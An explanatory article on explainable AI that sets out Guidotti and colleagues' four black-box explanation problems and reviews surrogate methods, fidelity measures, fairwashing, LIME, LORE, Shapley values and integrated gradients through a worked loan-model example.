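# Model explanation, outcome explanation, model inspection and transparent design: four kinds of black-box explanation problem

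## The four problems and how they are defined

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that outsiders, and sometimes even the people who built them, cannot understand. Such models can be wrong or arbitrary in ways that are hard to notice. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of 500,000 consumer records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least fifty points across three large American credit bureaus. That gap can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people subject to automated decisions some right to learn about the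 logic involved, though lawyers disagree about how much.

By then researchers had published many explanation methods, which did not all explain the same thing. Some produced a decision tree, others a curve or a heatmap over the pixels of a photograph. Guidotti and colleagues sorted these methods by which of four problems they solve: explaining a whole model, explaining one of its outputs, inspecting some property of it, or building a model that is understandable from the start. The same kind of object can solve more than one of these problems. A decision tree, for example, may be a simplified copy of another model, or it may be the model itself.

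### Predictors, black boxes and surrogates

A predictor is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. The description lists the values of the case's features, which are attributes such as income or age. We write a predictor as $b: \mathcal{X}^{(m)} \to \mathcal{Y}$, where $m$ is the number of features and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers. The notation $b(x) = y$ means that $b$ gives the answer $y$ for the case $x$. Most predictors of interest here come from machine learning, but a set of rules that an expert wrote by hand is also a predictor.

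A black box is a predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not understandable by people. A ten-line scoring rule that a bank keeps secret is a black box to applicants but not to the bank, and publishing it would solve the problem. A neural network remains a black box even when its weights are published, because people cannot follow how its millions of numbers produce a prediction.

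Guidotti and colleagues write $c$ for an interpretable predictor and $b$ for a black box. Researchers generally accept decision trees, lists of if-then rules and linear models as interpretable if they are small. A tree with thousands of branches may capture a model's logic perfectly and still be useless to a reader. Because understanding is hard to measure, researchers mostly measure size instead, such as the depth of a tree, the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the number of conditions in a rule.

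An explanation must be an accurate stand-in for the model, and a person must be able to understand it. Explanations can be global, covering the model's behaviour over all inputs, or local, covering its behaviour at or near one input. Post hoc explanations are made after the model has been trained. Many post hoc methods train a surrogate, an interpretable model that reproduces the black box's outputs, either for all inputs or near one input.

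Two measures are easy to mix up at this point. Accuracy compares a predictor's answers with the truth. Fidelity compares the surrogate's answers with those of the black box, whether or not the black box is right. Over a set $X$ of test cases, with $\hat{y}_x$ for the correct answer to case $x$,

$$\text{accuracy}(b) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[b(x) = \hat{y}_x], \qquad \text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[c(x) = b(x)],$$

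where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that a black box with two possible answers is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. If all five disagreements fall on cases that the black box got right, the surrogate is right on 75. If they all fall on cases that the black box got wrong, the surrogate is right on 85. In the latter case the surrogate is the better predictor, but it is better only where it departs from the model that it is supposed to explain.

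### A loan model with four cases

In an invented example to illustrate the definitions, a lender's model uses two yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income and whether they already have a loan. The four combinations are equally common. The model gives each combination a score, and the lender approves applications that score 0.5 or more.

| High income | Existing loan | Score | Decision |
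|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Approve |

Applicants do not see this table, but anyone who could submit four test applications and read the scores could reconstruct it, so the model is only nominally a black box. This method does not scale, because with thirty yes/no features the table has more than a billion rows. Even a complete copy of that table would not help a reader understand the model.

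The model outputs a score and a decision, and it matters which of them an explanation is about. Another model could give quite different scores and still approve and refuse the same people. A fidelity test on decisions would not distinguish the two models.

### The tree of problems

Guidotti and colleagues arrange the four problems as a tree with one main fork:

- Opening the black box
  - Black-box explanation
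    - Model explanation
    - Outcome explanation
    - Model inspection
  - Transparent design

Model explanation, outcome explanation and model inspection all start from an existing predictor, the black box. Investigators usually reverse-engineer it by feeding it inputs, recording its outputs and building the explanation from those pairs. They usually cannot access the data it was trained on. Transparent design starts from training data and involves no black box.

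The Pisa group has not always drawn the line between black-box explanation and transparent design in the same place. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) distinguish data scientists who must explain a model they build themselves from those who must explain a black box that others designed, which they consider the harder position. Suppose the lender trains a neural network and then fits a decision tree to its outputs. Pedreschi and colleagues would count this as explanation by design because the lender controls the whole process. In the survey, it is model explanation because the decision tree imitates a black box. The survey's criterion is easier to apply because one only has to check whether the problem contains a black box.

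The investigator's level of access also makes a large difference in practice. A regulator may be able to query the lender's model at will, while a consumer group may have only a fixed file of past decisions, perhaps with some features missing. Guidotti and colleagues mention these variants but set them aside, citing how little had been written about them at the time.

### The definitions

In the published survey the definitions carry the numbers 4.1 to 4.4, and all four treat the task as a form of classification.

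The model explanation problem (Definition 4.1) begins with a black box $b$ and a set of instances $X$. Some process $f$ derives from them an interpretable global predictor $c_g$, and an explanation logic $\varepsilon_g$ then turns that predictor into the explanation $E$:

$$c_g = f(b, X), \qquad E = \varepsilon_g(c_g, X).$$

The explanation must belong to a domain that people can interpret, such as decision trees or sets of rules. $X$ may be the original training data, some other sample of cases, or empty, since $f$ can generate cases at random and query the black box on them. The second step allows for different readers, since an analyst might want the whole surrogate tree while a manager might prefer a list of its most important features. For the loan model, one problem of this kind is to find a short rule that gives the same decision as the model for every applicant.

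The formal definition does not require $c_g$ to behave like $b$. Taken literally, a predictor that gives everybody the same answer would qualify. Guidotti and colleagues included the ability to mimic $b$ in the definition in the preprint of their survey, but the published version moves this requirement to the paragraph before the definition. The definition has to be read together with that requirement, because otherwise fidelity would have no role. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which studies how a company could use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, uses the published definition with the fidelity formula given above.

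The outcome explanation problem (Definition 4.2) has the same two steps, but with a single instance $x$ in place of the set:

$$c_l = f(b, x), \qquad e = \varepsilon_l(c_l, x).$$

Here $c_l$ is an interpretable local predictor, which only has to be accurate near $x$. The process $f$ might fit a small decision tree to the black box's outputs for cases similar to $x$, and the explanation $e$ would then be the path that $x$ takes through that tree. For the loan model, one could ask why an applicant with a low income and an existing loan was refused. For a single input, Aïvodji and colleagues set fidelity to 1 if $c_l(x) = b(x)$ and to 0 otherwise. This test is very lenient, since a predictor that outputs $b(x)$ for every case passes it. A stricter test must also cover the neighbours of $x$.

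For the model inspection problem (Definition 4.3) the inputs are again a black box and a set of instances, exactly as in model explanation. Only the output differs:

$$r = f(b, X),$$

where $r$ is a visual or textual representation of some property of $b$. The property might be how sensitive the output is to changes in one feature, or which neurons of a network are responsible for a certain decision. A question of this kind about the loan model is: how does the score change when an applicant goes from having no loan to having one?

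Guidotti and colleagues describe model inspection as lying somewhere between the other two, and separate it from model explanation by the absence of an interpretable global predictor. Fidelity cannot be measured for inspection, because it compares $c(x)$ with $b(x)$ and there is no $c$. A curve of average scores against income, for example, does not give a decision for any particular applicant, so there is nothing to check against the model's decisions. The curve can still mislead its reader, but Definition 4.3 includes no measure that would reveal this. The preprint definition required a visual representation of the black box's behaviour. The published definition also allows text, and covers one property rather than behaviour in general.

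The transparent design problem (Definition 4.4) does not involve a black box $b$. The task is to learn an interpretable predictor $c$ from a training dataset $D = \{X, \hat{Y}\}$, where $\hat{Y}$ holds the correct answers. Some logic then yields an explanation $\varepsilon_g(c, X)$ of the whole predictor if $c$ is globally interpretable, or an explanation $\varepsilon_l(c, x)$ of each single decision if it is only locally interpretable. A small decision tree offers both, since the tree is the global explanation and one applicant's path through it is a local one. Because the explanation does not copy another model, $c$ is judged on accuracy rather than fidelity. For the lender, the question is whether it could have learned, from its records of who repaid, a rule that its staff can read and that predicts repayment as well as $b$ does.

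| Problem | Given | To be returned | Interpretable predictor required? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | Black box $b$, instances $X$ | Explanation $E$, by way of a global predictor $c_g$ | Yes, as a copy of $b$ | High fidelity over many inputs; small enough to understand |
| Outcome explanation | Black box $b$, one instance $x$ | Explanation $e$, by way of a local predictor $c_l$ | Yes, as a copy of $b$ near $x$ | Same answer as $b$ at $x$, and preferably around it; small enough to understand |
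| Model inspection | Black box $b$, instances $X$ | Representation $r$ of some property of $b$ | No | An understandable view of the property; no fidelity test |
| Transparent design | Training data $D$ | Predictor $c$ | Yes, as the model itself | High accuracy; small enough to understand |

### How researchers have used the split

The Pisa group soon began organizing methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) restate the four problems as background, then sort methods by type of data and type of explanation. They wanted to help readers find methods that fit a given model, and which methods fit depends a good deal on whether the data are tables, images or text.

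Other researchers adopted the four problems unchanged. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers published at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They identified 312 that introduced an explanation method and recorded which of the four problems each addressed. Most of the methods explained single predictions. A paper could be labelled with several problems, so the categories could overlap. Nauta and colleagues also point out that a collection of outcome explanations can be a form of model inspection.

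The four problems also appear in medical ethics. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) presents them as the technical side of the black box problem, alongside an ethical side that includes the worry that clinicians who cannot follow a system's reasoning will miss its biases. It describes the model explanation problem as users' inability to understand the logic of the model as a whole, whereas Guidotti and colleagues define it as the task of finding an explanation in a form that people can interpret. A surrogate tree with high fidelity and few branches would complete that task, but a doctor could still read the tree without understanding why the model works as it does.

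## Explaining a whole model with a simpler copy

Most solutions to the model explanation problem build a global surrogate, and most of them follow the same five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. These may be records of real cases, invented cases, or real cases with some values changed at random.
2. Query the black box on each input and record its answer.
3. Fit an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, to these pairs. The black box's answers take the place of the correct answers, which nobody needs to know.
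4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in step 3.
5. Read the explanation off the fitted model. It may be the whole tree, or a list of the features that matter most in it.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong, because a surrogate can match the black box on the cases it learned from and do much worse on others. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, says the test cases must be new to the surrogate, or the estimate will be biased. They must also come from the real distribution of the data, so that each kind of case counts as often as it occurs. Researchers do not always follow this practice. Bodria and colleagues describe fidelity as agreement on the instances used to train the surrogate, which tends to overstate how well it matches the black box.

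### Trepan

Trepan is the classic algorithm of this kind. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) wanted to turn neural networks into decision trees because the networks predicted better than trees on many problems but were hard to understand.

An ordinary tree-learning program starts with all its training examples at the root and looks for the test that best separates the classes. It sends each example down the matching branch and repeats the search there, so the number of examples at each node shrinks quickly. With 300 patients at the root, a node four levels down may have only 20, and a test chosen using 20 patients is often poor.

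Trepan avoids this problem because it learns from a network, which can classify any invented patient, so it doesn't need a hospital to find diagnosed patients with a particular set of symptoms. For a node below the tests "over 60" and "high cholesterol", Trepan invents patients who meet both conditions, fills in their other features at random according to how often each value occurs in the training data, and has the network classify them. It can generate as many of these patients as it needs. In the 1996 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and invented together, before choosing each test.

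Filling in each feature separately ignores correlations between features and can produce patients who could not exist. In his thesis, Craven refined the method by letting Trepan model the data differently in different parts of the tree.

Trepan also differs from ordinary programs in the order in which it grows the tree. It always expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

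where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the tree's fidelity on those cases. A node that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and comes first. The tree therefore starts as a very crude description of the network and improves where there is most to gain.

The test at a node can have the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold". Trepan finds the best single condition and then tries adding others, one at a time. It turns a node into a leaf when there is high confidence that the network gives the same answer for nearly all cases there. The experiments required 95% confidence for at least 95% of cases. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

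They tried Trepan on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing two kinds of DNA sequence, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a popular tree-learning program, directly on the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes (C4.5 / Trepan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
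| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

Trepan's trees predicted better than the trees C4.5 learned from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. The node counts slightly understate the size of Trepan's trees, since one of its tests can contain several conditions. Counting conditions instead gives 17.5 for C4.5's heart disease trees and 20.8 for Trepan's. In the thesis, with up to 31 nodes and at least 10,000 cases for each test, fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8% across six tasks.

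### Methods that look inside the model

Trepan is a pedagogical method, meaning it only queries the model. Decompositional methods use the model's internals. With a neural network, some treat each hidden unit as a switch that is either on or off, and derive rules for when it is on. Craven and Shavlik objected that this approach assumed a switch was a good description of the unit and typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

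A pedagogical method works on any predictor because it doesn't use the predictor's internals. Craven applied Trepan to ensembles of twenty networks that diagnosed faults in telephone lines, and reached 89.3% fidelity. Nothing in the algorithm requires a neural network, but Bodria and colleagues list Trepan as specific to one type of model, which is how people have mostly used it. Guidotti and colleagues count any method that only queries the black box as generalizable to all black boxes, even if its inventors presented it as a way to explain one type.

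### What a fidelity figure is worth

Take the loan model from the previous section, which approves three of the four equally common kinds of applicant and refuses those with a low income and an existing loan. Three surrogates of its decisions might look like this:

| Surrogate | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 0 | 75% |
| Approve if income is high, otherwise refuse | 1 | 75% |
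| Refuse if income is low and there is an existing loan, otherwise approve | 2 | 100% |

The first surrogate agrees with the model three times out of four, but it explains nothing. No surrogate with a single condition agrees more often, but a tree of depth two reproduces the model exactly.

A surrogate that always gives the black box's most common answer has a fidelity equal to that answer's share. If a black box approves 98% of loan applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 98% fidelity. Any reported fidelity has to be compared with this baseline. One way is to calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and perfect fidelity the surrogate closes. For fidelity $F$ and baseline $B$, that share is $(F - B)/(1 - B)$, so 90% fidelity against a baseline of 75% closes 60% of the gap.

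*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests how well attackers can copy graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as products linked because people buy them together. In one series of runs, the average fidelity was 28.4% at each of four budgets, from 1,375 to 13,752 queries. Every copy in those runs predicted a single class for all inputs, so its fidelity was that class's share of the original's answers. In a rerun with ten copies at each of the same budgets, three to six copies per budget again predicted a single class.

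A tree trained on the data alone is a more demanding baseline. On the protein-coding task, the network was right on 94.1% of the test cases and the C4.5 tree on 90.3%, so both must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 84.4%. The C4.5 tree reached this agreement without learning from the network, so much of Trepan's 92.4% fidelity comes from the usual agreement between two good predictors of the same thing. Craven and Shavlik do not report the fidelity of the C4.5 trees or how often the networks gave their most common answer.

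The surrogate's size also matters, because a perfect copy can be as unreadable as a full table of the black box's answers. A surrogate with five conditions is far easier to read than one with five hundred, but if both have 90% fidelity, the fidelity figure alone does not distinguish them.

### Fairwashing

Many small surrogates may each agree with a black box on nine cases out of ten but disagree with it about different people. Someone could then choose the surrogate that makes the black box look best. Aïvodji and colleagues showed how a company could do this.

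They used two datasets with well-known biases. One contains US census records from 1994 and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other contains the records of offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained a random forest, a black box that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each dataset. They defined unfairness as the difference in how often the model gives a positive prediction to each of two groups (men and women in the census data, racial groups in the Florida data). They also set aside a "suing group" of people who, in the imagined scenario, complain about the decisions and demand an explanation.

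Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules that minimize

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

where disagreement is the share of the suing group on which the rule list and the forest differ, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and length count. Aïvodji and colleagues ran it with a range of weights and had it produce 50 rule lists each time. They discarded every list that was more than half as unfair as the forest and kept the one with the highest fidelity.

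On the census data, the forest had an unfairness of 0.13, while the chosen surrogate had an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. On the Florida data, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, with a fidelity of 74.8%. Aïvodji and colleagues then ran an auditing tool that ranks features by influence. Gender ranked second for the census forest and last for its surrogate.

The census result is more worrying, because the loan surrogate disagrees with the model about one person in four and should not convince a careful auditor. A trivial surrogate that gives everybody the same answer has an unfairness of exactly zero, because it treats all groups alike. For example, one that always approves would make the loan model look perfectly fair at 75% fidelity. Searching for fairer surrogates therefore favours trivial ones.

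An auditor who can measure fidelity separately for each group can limit the damage. Suppose that the surrogate $c$ disagrees with the model $b$ on a share $d_1$ of one group and $d_0$ of the other. Its rate of positive predictions in each group can then be off by at most that share, which gives

$$\text{unfairness}(b) \le \text{unfairness}(c) + d_1 + d_0.$$

If the surrogate has a gap of 6 percentage points and disagrees with the model on 5% of each group, the model's own gap is at most 16 points. This bound is loose, but it follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds however the company found its surrogate.

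Researchers have also compared fidelity across groups to detect fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews this work and notes that a large difference between groups is suspicious, but that every imperfect surrogate will show some difference and no one can completely rule out fairwashing in general. One reason is that the auditor may depend on the company for data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) mentions that a company can mislead auditors by publishing a biased sample of its decisions as proof of fairness, and describes audits that withstand sophisticated manipulation as an open problem. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies statistical tests that look for signs of such tampering in the data's distribution, and calls the situation an arms race. The bound above is also vulnerable to manipulation,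 since a company could answer the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses on customers.

### The objection that a copy is wrong somewhere

Fairwashing requires bad faith, but in 2018 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised an objection that also applies to surrogates built in good faith. If a surrogate agreed with the black box on every input, the lender could use the surrogate instead. Otherwise, it is wrong about what the black box does on some inputs, and people who rely on it may not know which ones. Rudin concluded that people should use models that are interpretable in the first place for high-stakes decisions.

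A surrogate can also match the model's decisions while relying on different features. Suppose that, in the lender's files, the applicants with a low income and an existing loan happen to be exactly those under 25. The rule "refuse if under 25" then has 100% fidelity on the files, even though the model never uses age. Querying the model on invented applicants of other ages would reveal the mistake, so Trepan's made-up cases can be useful even when real ones are plentiful.

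For some black boxes an exact copy is possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest or similar ensemble of trees into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output on every input. That tree may still be much too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that deciding whether a tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that does it quickly in all cases. Craven designed Trepan on the assumption that, for many problems, no concise description of the model has perfect fidelity. If he is right, a reader usually has to choose between an exact surrogate and a readable one.

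The usual reply to Rudin is that an approximation can be useful if its error is known. But a single fidelity figure doesn't show where the surrogate fails. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, gives each leaf of a surrogate tree its own fidelity, which is the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer for cases that reach that leaf. Readers can then judge how far to trust each branch.

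Craven's thesis describes a case in which it mattered where the surrogate's errors fell. He used Trepan to build a tree that predicted whether a network would forecast a rise or a fall in the next day's exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree's first test brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and further tests barely improved it, so by that measure the surrogate was mediocre. But when Craven simulated trading on the tree's predictions over 216 days, its profits closely followed those of the network. Most of the network's forecasts were for almost no change, and he suggests that the tree went wrong mainly on those days, when a trader loses little from a wrong prediction.

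This reply seems good enough for somebody who wants to understand the model's general behaviour, such as a trader or a bank's risk department, but it is much less helpful to an individual. If the lender refuses an applicant whom the surrogate would approve, the surrogate cannot explain the refusal, however high its fidelity is on everybody else. That applicant needs an explanation that is accurate for their own case.

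### Surrogates of neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have looked at how fidelity behaves when the black box is a neural network. Many of them measure it on numerical outputs, using a quantity called $R^2$. For a surrogate of a network,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two outputs}}{\text{variance of the network's outputs}}.$$

$R^2$ is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always giving their average. For the loan model's scores, the best linear surrogate is 0.35 plus 0.3 for a high income, and its $R^2$ is 0.5. It gives an existing loan a weight of zero, even though a loan changes every applicant's score by 0.3. A loan lowers the score of applicants with a low income and raises the score of those with a high income, and a linear model can only represent the average of these two effects, which is zero.

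Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to small networks with one or two hidden layers. One surrogate closely matched the predictions of a network for medical insurance costs, with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, however, the surrogate's $R^2$ was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. Somebody who wanted to learn what drives insurance costs would have done better to use the linear model trained on the data than the surrogate.

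The size of that loss may be specific to this network. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, the best linear surrogate would be the same as the best linear model of the data. Taken at face value, Eshbaugh's figures imply that most of the network's error was linear in the features, and a better-trained network should not have such an error. The general point still holds, because a network can be wrong and a surrogate fitted to it can copy its errors.

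Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's fidelity ($R^2$) was about 0.65 in that range but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth it stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted the actual prices better than the network did. Fidelity within the training range was therefore a poor guide to fidelity in the poorest tenth and to the two models' relative accuracy in the richest.

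The form of the surrogate matters more as networks grow. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares surrogates fitted near single inputs while adding layers to the network. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest, and the fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers. Trees with soft splits, which can send a case partly down each branch, kept a high $R^2$ throughout. But soft splits are harder to follow than yes/no tests, so these trees probably gain some of that fidelity by being less readable.

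A tree also needs features that mean something to the reader. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) works with a simple kind of graph neural network. It first builds a vocabulary of true-or-false statements about each node, then fits a shallow tree to the network's predictions using only those statements. It treats any disagreement between the tree and the network as the tree's error, and traces it to either the limit on the tree's depth or the vocabulary. A deeper tree can fix errors caused by the depth limit, but no tree can capture something the network responds to if the vocabulary has no statement for it.

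## Explaining a single prediction

In outcome explanation, the surrogate only has to be right near one input. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that this should usually be possible, because a model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it accepts from those it refuses, is probably simple around any particular case, though it may be complicated over the whole dataset. If it were complicated around every case, the model would probably be overfitted, meaning it had learned accidents of its training data.

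The main families of methods interpret the question "Why did the model give this output?" differently. Two applicants from the loan model, Ana and Ben, illustrate the differences. Both have an existing loan. Ana has a high income, and the lender approves her with a score of 0.8. Ben has a low income, and the lender refuses him with a score of 0.2.

### Local surrogates: LIME and LORE

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known local surrogate method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out in five steps:

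1. Describe the input in terms that a person understands, such as which words a text contains or which patches make up a photograph.
2. Make variants of the input by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Query the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

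In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the black box's numerical output, $z$ is a variant of the input $x$, $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ has at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. In LIME, asking "why" means asking which parts of the input raise or lower the output in this neighbourhood.

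The answer depends on the width. Suppose that we explain Ana's score using all four kinds of applicant as variants, and let $D^2$ be the number of features on which they differ from her. If one difference gives a weight of $w$, two give $w^2$. The fitted coefficients are then:

| Weight $w$ of a variant with one difference | High income | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
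| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Equal weights give the global linear surrogate from the previous section, and a very narrow neighbourhood gives the effect of changing one of Ana's features while leaving the other alone. Every row is a correct fit, and the model doesn't determine which one to report. The surrogate can also fail to reproduce the output it is meant to explain. At $w = 0.5$, it gives Ana a score of 0.73 instead of the model's score of 0.8.

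Ribeiro and colleagues mention two further limits. If the model is far from linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. The simplified description can also leave out what matters. For example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that LIME can give notably different explanations for very similar inputs.

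LORE replaces LIME's linear model with a decision tree. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) objected in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* that LIME generates its variants at random, without regard to where the decision boundary lies. LORE uses a genetic algorithm instead, which repeatedly mixes and mutates copies of the input and keeps the most useful. Half of the search favours variants close to the input that get the same decision, and the other half favours close variants that get the opposite one. LORE then fits a tree to about 1,000 of these cases. The input's path through the tree gives a rule, such as "refuse if the applicant is at most 25, works as a clerk and has an income of at most 900". The paths to the opposite decision that break the fewest of these conditions give counterfactual rules, such as "accept if the income is above 900 and the other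 conditions stay the same".

On data about criminal defendants, LORE's local tree matched the black box's decision on the case being explained 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a single global tree. On German credit data, the figures were 92.5% and 88.0%. The local trees were also shallower, with an average depth of just under five in both datasets, while the global trees had depths of 12 and 6. But the local tree still gave a different decision from the black box for about one person in seventeen in the first dataset and one in thirteen in the second, and in those cases its rule explains a decision the black box did not make.

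### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prediction, the players are the features and the payoff is the gap between the model's output and some reference output. Let $v(S)$ be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in a set $F$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

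This is the change in the expected output when we learn the value of feature $i$, averaged over every order in which we could learn the features. Explaining the prediction now means dividing the gap among the features.

For the loan model, we take the average score of 0.5 as the reference and average over whatever we don't know:

| What we know | Expected score for Ana | Expected score for Ben |
|---|---|---|
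| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Loan only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income and loan | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If we learn Ana's income first, it adds 0.15. If we learn it second, it adds 0.3. Her income therefore gets the average, 0.225. Her loan adds nothing if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so it gets 0.075. The two values sum to 0.3, which is the gap between her score and the average. Ben's values are −0.225 for income and −0.075 for the loan. (The two middle rows are also points on partial dependence curves, which a later section covers.)

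Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output. Features missing from the input must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its value must not fall. LIME's usual weights break the first or third property, but Lundberg and Lee found other weights for which a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values.

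The proof is less decisive than it sounds. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it takes $v$ as given, and the choice of $v$ matters. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that the reference is typically either an average output or the output for a chosen baseline input. In the loan model, three possible references have the same score of 0.5, yet they give Ana three different explanations:

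| Reference | Value for income | Value for loan |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all applicants | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Applicant with low income and no loan | 0.3 | 0 |
| Applicant with high income and no loan | 0 | 0.3 |

All three are right, but they compare Ana with different people. The values also depend on whether we explain the score or the decision. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average is 0.75, and Ben's income and loan get −0.375 each. When we explained his score, income got three times the value that the loan did.

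When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on how $v$ is defined. Lundberg and Lee define it using the cases that match the known features, but many implementations assume that the features are independent and fill in the unknown ones separately. Suppose again that the applicants with a low income and a loan are exactly those under 25, and add age to the list of features. Under the first approach, Ben's age gets −0.175, his income −0.1 and his loan −0.025. Age's attribution is the largest in size although the model never uses age, because knowing that Ben is under 25 is enough to predict his score. Under the second approach, age gets zero, as it should if we want to know what the model uses. But the method must then query the model about older applicants with a low income and a loan, whom the lender has never seen.

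### Integrated gradients

Computing exact Shapley values requires an output for each of the $2^M$ subsets of $M$ features, which is infeasible for a photograph with thousands of pixels. For a neural network, however, computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, takes little computation.

The gradient at the input can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

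$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, one picks a baseline such as a black image, takes between 20 and 300 small steps towards the input, averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change in each feature. The results add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If they don't, there were too few steps. "Why" means how the output's change builds up on the way from the baseline. (The 2018 survey files this method under model inspection, a choice discussed in a later section.)

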